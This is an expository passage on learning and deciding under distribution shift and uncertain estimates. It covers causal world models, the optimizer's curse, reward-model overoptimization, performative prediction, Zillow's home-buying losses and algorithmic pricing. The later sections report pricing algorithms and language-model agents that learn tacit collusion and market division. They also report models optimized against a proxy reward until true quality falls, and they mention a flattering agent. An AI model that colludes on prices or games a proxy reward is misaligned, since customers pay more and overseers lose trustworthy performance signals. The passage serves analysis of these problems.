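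### What the theorems assume

The main proofs cover only decisions that don't affect the environment. Diagnosis and prediction usually qualify, as does ordering stock if customers don't react to it, but driving a car doesn't. The shifts are local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores all the other variables, such as fixing its value or adding a constant to it. The agent must cope with such shifts in every relevant variable, including ones it can't observe.

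The agent is also told which shift has occurred. This assumption makes the theorem stronger, because an agent that must detect a shift itself needs everything it would need if it were told about the shift.

No deployed system has to handle such a large set of shifts. A system without a causal model must fail under some of them, but it may never encounter those. Here, "learned a causal model" means only that someone could compute the model from the agent's policy, so an enormous table listing the right action for every shift would qualify. The theorems don't show whether a network stores anything like a causal graph, or how much computation it would take to derive a good policy from a causal model.

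The clearest practical consequence of these results is that training data must contain enough information to identify causes. Suppose hospital records show that fever and infection go together. The records fit both the true account, that infection causes fever, and a false one, that fever causes infection. Now the hospital gives every patient a drug that lowers temperature. A system that had learned the false account would predict that the infections had gone, when in fact they remain and a normal temperature no longer means much. A system can't handle this shift reliably unless its data or its designers' assumptions settle which causes which. The example also shows that a change to the inputs isn't always a covariate shift, because the drug alters the relation between temperature and infection.

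Later work covers agents whose decisions affect utility through the environment, which is called mediation. One example is *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026). *General agents contain world models* (2025) varies the agent's goals instead of its surroundings. It shows how to recover the probabilities of each action's outcomes from the policy of an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals over several steps. However, an agent whose goal is only immediate reward can be optimal without learning those probabilities. Achieving many goals also doesn't require knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, so it demands less causal knowledge than coping with many distribution shifts.

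### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

Developers and regulators usually see a system in a few settings and want to know what it will do in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far observers can predict this in a favourable case, where they know what the agent is trying to maximise and the agent chooses the best action according to its own causal model. The agent is also "grounded", meaning its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the setting where it was observed.

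In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. Two of every five patients have good blood pressure. The AI then chooses treatments for patients who take a second drug that gives them all good blood pressure. The table shows the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, under two causal models that the AI might have.

| AI's causal model | Original patients: treatment 0 | Original patients: treatment 1 | With second drug: treatment 0 | With second drug: treatment 1 |
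|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The two models agree on everything about the original patients, including how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome occurs, and an AI with either model gives them treatment 1. For patients on the second drug, an AI with the first model still chooses treatment 1, while one with the second model switches to treatment 0. Watching an AI treat the original patients therefore can't show which treatment it will choose for patients on the second drug.

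Sometimes observers can at least rule out an action. Let $z$ be the condition that the shift imposes on everyone, here good blood pressure, and let $Y$ be 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. If the AI sees no other information about the patient, observers can be sure that it won't choose action $d^*$ in the new setting exactly when some other action $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(z,\,Y=1)+P_{d^*}(z,\,Y=0)>1$$

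Patients who already had good blood pressure respond as before. The others could respond in any way, so the test assumes the worst for $d$ and the best for $d^*$. In the example, the sum is 0.6 for ruling out treatment 0 and 0.2 for ruling out treatment 1, so observers can't rule out either. The sum for ruling out treatment 0 would be 1.3 if nine in ten patients had already had good blood pressure, treatment 1 had worked for 80% of all patients, and treatment 0 had failed in half of all patients while their blood pressure was good. Observers could then be sure that the AI wouldn't choose treatment 0.

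Prediction therefore works best when the new condition was already common in the old setting. Bellot and colleagues also prove that no one can tell from an AI's behaviour alone whether it regards its own decisions as fair or harmful. Real systems pose a harder problem than their example because the goal may also be unknown, as it was in CoinRun.

Testing the system under deliberate changes partly solves this problem. Giving the medical AI a few simulated patients who take the second drug would show which treatment it chooses for them. Richens and Everitt's theorems imply that if an agent chose well under enough such changes, observers could infer its whole causal model from its choices and then calculate what it would do under the rest. But they would first have to establish that it chooses well under the changes they haven't tried.

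## When the best-looking option is chosen from uncertain estimates

Estimates from a finite sample contain errors even if the objective, the data and the model are right and the world doesn't change. These errors have little effect in the shop's ordering problem, where an order learned from 100 recorded days forgoes about 0.6 a day. They matter more when an agent compares many options and picks the one with the highest estimate, because an option can rank first by being good or by being overestimated by chance.

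Suppose the owner wants to open a second shop and runs a trial stall at each of ten sites for 25 days. All ten sites would earn an average of 90 a day, though the owner doesn't know this. Daily profit from an order of 60 units has a standard deviation of about 100, so a 25-day average has a standard error (the typical size of its error) of about 20. Each site's estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions of the trial. But the highest of the ten estimates averages about 121, so an owner who chooses that site will, on average, expect about 31 a day more than the shop earns.

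| Sites tried | Highest estimate, on average | What the chosen site earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 107 | 90 |
| 10 | 121 | 90 |
| 30 | 131 | 90 |
| 100 | 140 | 90 |

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. The proof takes one line. Let $V_i$ be the estimate for site $i$ and $\mu_i$ its true value. Write $i^*$ for the site with the highest estimate and $j$ for the site that is truly best. Then

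$$\mathbb{E}[V_{i^*}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[V_j]\;=\;\mu_j\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[\mu_{i^*}]$$

Site $j$ truly earns at least as much as any other site, and its estimate is unbiased. The chosen site's estimate is never lower than site $j$'s, so on average it is at least as high as what the chosen site earns. This holds even if the errors aren't independent or normally distributed. However, errors shared by all the estimates don't change the ranking or add to the average disappointment. If half the variance of the errors came from weather that affected every stall equally, the highest of ten estimates would average about 112.

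*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias from Jensen's inequality and relates it to overfitting. A learner that minimises its average loss on the training examples is also choosing the best-looking option from noisy estimates, so its average training loss tends to understate its loss on new cases.

In practice, options usually differ in true value, which reduces the disappointment but doesn't remove it. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, measuring both the spacing and the disappointment in standard errors. An error in the simulation made the paper's original figures for this case too low, and Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) replaced them.

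| Spacing between true values | Disappointment, as first published | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

If three sites would truly earn 70, 90 and 110 a day, and an owner estimates each with a standard error of 20, the site with the highest estimate will be the best one almost three times in four. An owner who chooses that site will still earn, on average, about 11 a day less than expected.

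### Correcting the estimates

Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, points out that the curse is an overly optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. This is right if the estimates are equally precise and the owner has to pick one of the sites. But an owner who could instead rent out the stall equipment for 100 a day would turn that down for a site that seems to earn 121, and end up 10 a day worse off.

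Unequal precision can also lead the owner to the wrong site. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior belief about what sites earn. If true earnings across the city are normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and site $i$'s estimate has a normal error with standard error $\sigma_i$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\hat v_i=m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}\,(V_i-m)$$

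Each estimate moves towards the average, and noisier estimates move further. With $m=90$ and $\tau=20$, a site with an estimate of 115 and a standard error of 5 drops to 113.5, while one with an estimate of 125 and a standard error of 40 drops to 97. The correction therefore changes the owner's choice from the second site to the first.

An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, but the owner has the estimate and needs to infer the true value. The correction does this using a prior. If the prior is right, $\hat v_i$ is the average true value of sites with that estimate, so choosing the site with the largest $\hat v_i$ leads to no disappointment on average.

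*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a summary for general readers, describes this solution as straightforward, but one commenter replied that it wasn't obvious which prior to use. The owner needs $m$, $\tau$ and every $\sigma_i$. With $\tau=20$, the estimate of 121 drops only to 105.5, which is still too high if all the sites really earn 90. The owner can check $\tau$ against the estimates, whose variance should be about $\tau^2+400$. If the variance is roughly 400, noise alone can explain the differences between sites. But ten estimates give only a rough idea of the variance, and the calculation relies on knowing the standard error. In 2007, Gelman, Rogard and Lu considered two approaches to the problem: this kind of hierarchical model and the bootstrap, which simulates new data to estimate the size of the bias.

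The owner could avoid using the prior by running the stall at the winning site for another 25 days and basing the forecast only on the new results, which would average 90. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants an accurate forecast for the winner or the smallest regret from the choice.

### Overestimated values in Q-learning

In reinforcement learning an agent may take the maximum of noisy estimates millions of times. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each time the agent receives a reward $r$ and lands in a new state $s'$, it moves the estimate towards

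$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The maximum is too high on average, for the same reason as the best site's estimate, and the agent then uses it to update its estimates for the states that lead to this one. Suppose every state offers ten equally good actions, and their estimates always vary independently around their average with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten is then expected to be 1.54 above that average. If $B$ is the average overestimate and $\gamma$ is 0.9, each update produces a new overestimate of $0.9(B+1.54)$, so $B$ settles at about 14, compared with 1.54 for a single choice.

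Q-learning converges on the right values if the agent stores a separate value for each state and action and visits them all often enough for the errors to average out. A neural network has to approximate values for far more situations than it has seen, so some errors remain. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) found substantial overestimates in some Atari 2600 games played by DQN, the type of network that Qian and colleagues later used in their taxi and cliff experiments. Overestimates do harm when they are larger for some actions than for others, since an equal overestimate for every action wouldn't change the agent's choices.

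Van Hasselt's remedy, which he first proposed in 2010, resembles the owner's extra 25 days at the winning site. The agent learns two sets of estimates, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, from different experiences. It uses one to choose the next action and the other to value it:

$$r+\gamma\,Q_2\big(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q_1(s',a')\big)$$

If the two sets have independent errors, an overestimate in $Q_1$ no longer raises the value. The value can instead be too low, because $Q_1$ sometimes picks an inferior action, which $Q_2$ then values correctly. Double DQN, the version for neural networks, reduced the overestimates and scored much better on several games. To avoid training a second network, it values actions with the target network, an older copy of the network that chooses them. The two copies therefore share many errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the bias as only partly mitigated.

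### Optimising against a learned reward

Developers of language models often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and then optimise the language model for high predicted reward. Unlike revenue in the shop, predicted reward is an estimate of the right quantity, and its errors arise partly because the reward model learned from a limited number of comparisons.

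Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the optimisation continues. Human judgements were too expensive for this, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a GPT-3-series language model against each proxy, using reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, just as the owner keeps the best-looking site.

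In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. The gold scores fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. By the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

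Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a penalty for divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

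The optimizer's curse explains only part of this. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true reward follows the same shrinkage formula as the owner's $\hat v_i$, so it rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Suppose true earnings across the city have a standard deviation of 20. On average, the best-looking of ten sites has an estimate of 134 and earns 112, while the best-looking of a hundred has an estimate of 161 and earns 125. Searching more widely increases both the disappointment and the profit. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise in their proxies violates the assumptions or some other problem also contributed.

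Choosing from more options can lead to a worse choice if the estimates are much noisier for a few bad options. Suppose one site in a hundred earns nothing, but its estimate has a standard error of 100. The best-looking of ten sites then earns about 111 on average, the best of a hundred 119, the best of a thousand 96 and the best of ten thousand 15. Earnings eventually fall because a worthless site with a huge positive error is rare in a short list but almost certain to appear in a very long one. A reward model might be similarly unreliable on strange answers, which only a strong search finds, but the experiment doesn't establish that this was the cause.

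Rafailov and colleagues later found the same pattern in methods that use no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

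Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the outcome. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, possible answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a prompt makes each answer relevant with probability $p$. If the developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

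$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit on data follows from the same mathematics as the table of shop sites. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the best of $N$ normal draws exceeds the average by no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. Aouad and colleagues construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the bound, even when the comparisons are noisy.

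Tests of the rule used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted better than linear or square-root growth. More data helps very slowly. If every answer is relevant, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 25%. The permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, since allowing less wastes information and allowing more risks over-optimisation. But the theory describes the best achievable gain, which levels off with more optimisation, so it doesn't explain why actual gold scores fall. The experiments also used the gold model as a substitute for people.

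### Optimised portfolios and equal division

Investors face a similar problem to the site problem, but they can split their money among the options. The standard method, mean-variance optimisation, chooses the mix with the best balance of expected return and risk. If $\mu$ lists the expected returns above that of a safe investment and $\Sigma$ holds the variances and covariances of the returns, the best weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. With 50 funds, the investor needs 50 expected returns and 1,275 variances and covariances. An investor who estimates these from past prices will tend to put too much money into funds that have been lucky.

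DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared mean-variance optimisation with dividing the money equally, known as the 1/N rule. They tested 14 models on seven datasets, including versions of mean-variance optimisation designed to reduce estimation error. They judged each model by its return relative to risk, its certainty-equivalent return (the safe return an investor would accept instead) and how much trading it required. No model was consistently better than equal division on any of these measures when tested on data not used for the estimates.

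They also used figures typical of the American stock market to calculate how much history the basic method would need to beat equal division. Investors commonly use 120 months, but the method would need about 3,000 months with 25 assets and about 6,000 months, or 500 years, with 50.

A rough calculation shows why the numbers are so large. Suppose a fund earns on average 5 percentage points a year more than a safe investment, with a standard deviation of 20 points. After ten years, the estimate of that average has a standard error of 6.3 points, which is larger than the average itself. After 500 years, the standard error would be 0.9 points, provided the fund and the market had stayed the same.

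Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, reply that equal division appears to win because the tests estimated expected returns from short rolling samples, which often yield implausible figures. Their optimised portfolios usually beat equal ones when they used longer samples, or even simple made-up but plausible assumptions. Kritzman and colleagues made the same case again in 2025. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, find that investors with a modest ability to forecast returns benefit substantially from optimising, even after trading costs, and benefit more as they consider more assets.

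These results are compatible. DeMiguel and colleagues show that a decade of prices is a poor basis for optimisation, and their critics show that optimisation works with better inputs. An investor may not have better inputs, and one who wrongly trusts their own forecasts will do worse than one who divides their money equally. Plausible assumptions also act as a prior, because they keep extreme estimates out of the calculation. Equal division is the limiting case, because the mean-variance formula produces equal weights when an investor assumes that all the assets have the same expected return, variance and correlations with one another.

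### Why a biased rule can be the better one

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses the portfolio result to argue for simple rules. In *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, Collins quotes his conclusion that investors could switch to the complex method in the year 2500, if the same stocks were still around, but comments that the academic record behind the story is less clear-cut. Gigerenzer belongs to a school that studies ecological rationality, the fit between a decision rule and the environment in which people use it. On this view, a rule that ignores information can be the rational choice where estimates are poor.

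The argument rests on a decomposition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in its entry on bounded rationality. Let $r$ be the true value and $h$ an estimate that depends on which sample the agent happened to get. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-h)^2\big]=\big(r-\mathbb{E}[h]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(h)$$

Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the estimates from many samples. Variance measures how much the estimate changes from sample to sample. A simple rule often has more bias but less variance than a complex one, so its total error can be smaller.

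With ten shop sites, the owner could forecast each site's earnings from its own estimate, which is unbiased and has a variance of 400. The owner could instead use the average of all ten estimates as the forecast for every site. This average has a variance of only 40, but it is biased for any site that differs from the average. The shared forecast has the smaller total error when the standard deviation of the sites' true earnings is below about 19. If longer trials cut each estimate's standard error from 20 to 5, that limit falls to about 4.7. The better rule depends on how much the sites differ and how much data the owner has, which is what the ecological school means by fit.

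However, a smaller forecasting error doesn't always lead to a better choice. The shared forecast is the same for every site, so an owner who relies on it might as well pick at random. Picking the site with the highest individual estimate is better whenever the sites differ at all, provided the estimates are equally precise and their errors are independent. An investor who follows individual estimates takes on a risk that the owner doesn't, by concentrating money in a few lucky funds.

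The bias-variance argument for ignoring information also relies on an expectation. Expected squared error is an expected loss, and certainty-equivalent return, one of the measures on which equal division was competitive, is derived from expected utility. Someone who adopts a simple rule because it does better on average is still maximising expected performance, but by choosing among rules instead of individual actions. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality likewise maximises expected performance by choosing among programs. Rational analysis, a related approach in cognitive science, optimises explicitly. It specifies an organism's goals, environment and computational limits, and works out the best behaviour under those conditions. By this reasoning, forgetting can be an advantage, because a memory system should keep ready the memories most likely to be useful.

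The ecological school has a good case against treating noisy estimates as true values, but not against expected utility, since a Bayesian with a sensible prior wouldn't treat them that way either. The school's harder challenge concerns Savage's large worlds, where nobody can list the possibilities, let alone calculate how well a rule will do on average across them. People then have to judge rules by their track records, which are also noisy estimates. If an investor tests 15 equally good rules on past data and adopts the best performer, its record will overstate its merit by about 1.7 standard errors if the errors are independent. The overstatement will be smaller if the rules did well and badly in the same years, as is likely.

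## When people and other agents respond to the system

A rule's track record also becomes a poor guide if people change their behaviour once someone starts using the rule. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), made this argument about the models that economists used to compare government policies. They fitted equations to past data, then simulated the economy under each policy:

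$$y_{t+1}=F(y_t,x_t,\theta,\varepsilon_t)$$

Here $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ the policy, $\varepsilon$ random shocks and $\theta$ the fitted parameters. The simulations changed $x$ and kept $\theta$ fixed. But $\theta$ summarises how firms and households make decisions, and those decisions depend partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy also changes $\theta$.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Existing estimates treated every change in the credit as permanent. If firms instead know that the credit is typically on for one year and off for five, they have a reason to buy while it lasts. Lucas calculated that the credit's effect on how much equipment they want is then about 4.5 times as large.

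Another example concerns inflation. Sellers see the prices of their own goods before they learn how much prices have risen in general. When inflation is unexpectedly high, they mistake part of it for stronger demand and produce more:

$$\text{output}=\text{normal output}+c\,(\text{inflation}-\text{expected inflation})$$

If people have long expected 2% inflation, the records show higher output in years when inflation reached 4%. A government that tries to exploit this by holding inflation at 4% gains extra output only until people come to expect 4%.

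Lucas accepted that the models were good at short-term forecasting, but they had succeeded under the old policies, which was no evidence that they would succeed under new ones. The pneumonia model had the same limitation, since it predicted deaths accurately only for patients who got the usual care. Lucas's argument doesn't establish how strongly or quickly people will respond. He expected most adaptation to be slow, and thought economists could forecast it if the government announced a clear rule and kept to it.

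The same thing can happen in the shop. Suppose a few past customers asked for a discount and would have left without one, so discounts look profitable in the records. The program starts charging 3 instead of 5 to anyone who asks. Customers tell one another, and soon everybody asks. With demand unchanged and the order still at 60, the shop still sells 42 units a day on average, but revenue falls from 210 to 126 and profit from 90 to 6.

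Retraining on the new records barely helps. At a price of 3, the best order is 33.3, which yields a profit of 16.7. The program has adjusted its stock to a price that its own rule produced. Ending the discount would restore the profit of 90, but the program can't learn this from the new records because nobody in them pays 5.

### Predictions that change what they predict

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study this problem in machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

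Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of cases that results from using the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ the loss. There are then two ways for a model to be best:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta)\qquad\qquad\theta_{\text{opt}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data it would produce.

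The two can differ even with a single parameter. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same formulas fit a lender with two equally large groups of applicants. At a standard interest rate, 70% of the risky group and 30% of the safer group would default. The lender forecasts $50\%+\theta$ for the risky group and $50\%-\theta$ for the safer one, and sets interest rates accordingly. Each percentage point added to or subtracted from a forecast moves that group's default rate a quarter of a point in the same direction.

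| Model | Forecast, risky group | Actual defaults, risky group | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before any forecasts | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Retrained once | 75% | 76.3% | 0.181 |
| Stable | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

Retraining leads to the stable model, whose forecasts are correct. The optimal model's forecasts are wrong by 10 points, but its squared error is lower because more extreme interest rates make both groups' outcomes easier to predict. "Optimal" refers only to the lender's forecasting error. The optimal model does not give the best result for the risky group, 80% of whom default under it.

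In this example, each round of retraining removes three-quarters of the remaining distance to the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges in general if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits how far the distribution moves when the parameters change, $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes, and $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss. Each round then multiplies the distance by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If people react too strongly, retraining may never settle. An app that predicts a clear road may send so many drivers there that it causes a jam. After retraining it predicts a jam, the drivers stay away, and the road is clear again.

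Every stable model also lies within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimal one, where $L_z$ limits how sharply the loss varies with the data. Retraining is therefore reasonable when people respond only weakly to the model. When they respond more strongly, retraining can fail badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which it converges to the model with the highest loss.

More careful learning doesn't solve this. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online learner whose total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds converges to stability. Regret here compares the learner with alternatives on the data its own models produced, so a learner can have almost no regret and still be far from the optimum. To find the optimum, the lender would have to learn how defaults respond to its forecasts, for example by trying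 different forecasts.

People also respond deliberately. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a credit score of at least 600, and applicants can add up to 30 points by rearranging their accounts, without becoming more likely to repay. Everyone between 570 and 600 does so and gets a loan. The bank can undo this by raising the threshold to 630. It then lends to the same people as it would if nobody manipulated their score, but applicants whose original scores are between 600 and 630 now have to manipulate them to get a loan.

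Perdomo and colleagues treat such strategic behaviour as a special case of performative prediction. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) points out that the performative prediction framework assumes people's responses change smoothly and doesn't model what they want. A bank that knew what applicants wanted, and what manipulation cost them, could work out the threshold of 630 in advance.

### Zillow's home-buying business

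Zillow, an American property website, has published automated estimates of home values since 2006. It later began making offers to homeowners, and renovated and resold the homes it bought. On the investor call where it announced that it was closing this business, Zillow (2021) said it had needed to forecast prices accurately three to six months ahead and had aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even. Its margin was 5.8% in the second quarter of 2021, and it expected a loss of 5% to 7% on homes sold in the fourth quarter.

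Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. The company wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million that quarter and forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the next. That forecast was too pessimistic. Zillow's *Form 10-K* puts the write-down for the whole year at $407.9 million. The segment that included home buying lost $650 million on Zillow's adjusted measure, which leaves out costs such as interest. The Real Deal (2022) puts the loss at $880 million.

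According to the annual report, half of the public estimates for homes not on the market were wrong by more than 7.26%, and half of those for homes listed for sale were wrong by more than 2.65%. Zillow didn't simply offer owners the public estimate, but these errors are large compared with a target of 2 points. Errors in individual prices would matter less if they averaged out over thousands of purchases, but that happens only if the errors are independent and don't affect which offers owners accept.

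Owners have information that a model lacks, such as whether the basement floods. Suppose each owner knows exactly what their home is worth, the company's estimates have a standard error of 5%, and it offers 6.4% less than its estimate. If owners accept only offers above the true value, one in ten accepts. Although the average offer is 6.4% too low, the company overpays by an average of 2.4% for the homes it buys. Picking the highest of several noisy estimates leads to a similar disappointment, but here the owners make the selection.

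The problem grows if all the estimates are wrong in the same direction.

| Error shared by all estimates | Offers accepted | Average overpayment on homes bought |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points too low | 1% | 1.7% |
| None | 10% | 2.4% |
| 5 points too high | 39% | 3.5% |

A company whose estimates lag behind a rising market buys few homes. If its estimates are too high because growth has slowed, it buys many, and its total overpayment is almost six times what it would be with no shared error. But if owners would accept 6.4% less than the true value for a quick sale, half of them would take the original offers, and the company would pay 2.4% less than the homes were worth.

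Zillow's actual acceptance rate was about 10%, but owners would also turn down offers that were too low, so this isn't evidence that their private information caused Zillow's losses. Zillow didn't include private information among its reasons for closing. Owners presumably knew as much about their homes in the second quarter, when Zillow made money, so private information alone can't explain the reversal. At most, it was already costing Zillow money then, and unexpectedly fast price growth hid the loss.

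Zillow attributes its losses to the housing market. Its finance chief said on the call that its forecasts hadn't kept up with rapidly rising prices in the first half of 2021, and that the company had decided to buy faster. Price growth then slowed sharply. Zillow could lose money even while prices were rising, because it had paid for growth that didn't come. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said it would be naive to assume that such events wouldn't happen again.

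Investors who sued Zillow blame its managers. According to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (2024), they allege that Zillow originally based its offers on an algorithm and the judgement of pricing analysts, then added systematic "overlays" to catch up with competitors. Midpage's summary of an earlier ruling puts the alleged overlays at 4 to 8 percentage points above the algorithm's recommendations. If that is right, the overlays could account for a loss of the size Zillow expected, even if the algorithm was working well. These remain allegations. On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal, which concerned only whether investors could sue as a class (Real Estate News, 2026).

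A third explanation is renovation capacity. Zillow blamed a labour shortage when it stopped signing contracts in October 2021. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that it became clear only later that the company had also overpaid for homes. The explanations are compatible, because higher offers bring in more homes, which take longer to renovate, so the company has to forecast prices further ahead. Separating the causes would require Zillow's records of the algorithm's recommendations, the company's offers and each home's sale price.

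Published estimates can also influence the prices later used to check them. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) models this feedback and finds that it makes the pricing algorithm overconfident. If an estimate is 10% too high and the buyer and seller settle halfway between it and the true value, the sale price is 5% too high, and the estimate's error appears to be only about half its actual size.

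### Pricing algorithms that learn to charge more

A system's surroundings may include other systems that are also learning. Suppose two competing shops each set a high or a low price every day. Each earns 90 if both charge the high price and 50 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 120 and its rival earns 20. On any single day, a shop earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does.

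Over many days, the best price depends on how the rival will react. Suppose the rival charges the high price until the shop undercuts it, and the low price forever after. With a discount factor of 0.9, undercutting is worth $120+0.9\times50/0.1=570$, while keeping the high price is worth $90/0.1=900$. Keeping the price high is then fully rational for the shop, and also for the rival if it expects the shop to react the same way. Customers then pay more than they would if the shops competed.

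In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues tested whether pricing algorithms would learn to collude by themselves. They had Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but each could see the previous round's prices. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would earn over competing firms. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

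That response suggests the high prices depended on a threat of retaliation, as in the shops' case. But the usual guarantee for Q-learning assumes a fixed environment, and each program's environment included another program that was still learning. The high prices may therefore partly reflect poor learning. *Collusion by mistake*, cited in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), argues that programs may charge high prices because they haven't explored enough to discover that undercutting is profitable. Such a program is making an error that happens to benefit both sellers, rather than colluding rationally.

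Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, without needing hundreds of thousands of rounds. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions substantially changed how high prices went. Fish and colleagues analysed the agents' behaviour and identified concern about price wars as one cause of the high prices. They found similar results in auctions. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several goods to produce instead of setting prices, and they divided the market between themselves.

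An agent that keeps its price high to avoid a price war is rational if its rival would really start one, because a high price is then the best response. If the rival wouldn't, the agent is forgoing profit, and it won't find out unless it tries a lower price, just as the flattering agent never learned what reward it would get for correcting users. Either way, the owners of both agents can be satisfied with the results, because customers pay the higher prices and neither agent's objective includes their losses.

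### A marketplace of buying and selling agents

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers built a simulated market in which language-model agents act for both customers and businesses. The customers' agents search for businesses, ask questions, may negotiate, and pay, while the businesses' agents respond. The customers and businesses are synthetic, so the researchers know what each customer wants and can compare the outcome with the best possible match. The main experiments used 100 customers and 300 businesses that sold things like restaurant meals and home repairs.

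The strongest models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but only when the search tool gave them a near-perfect list of businesses. Their results got much worse as the number of options grew. All the models also strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

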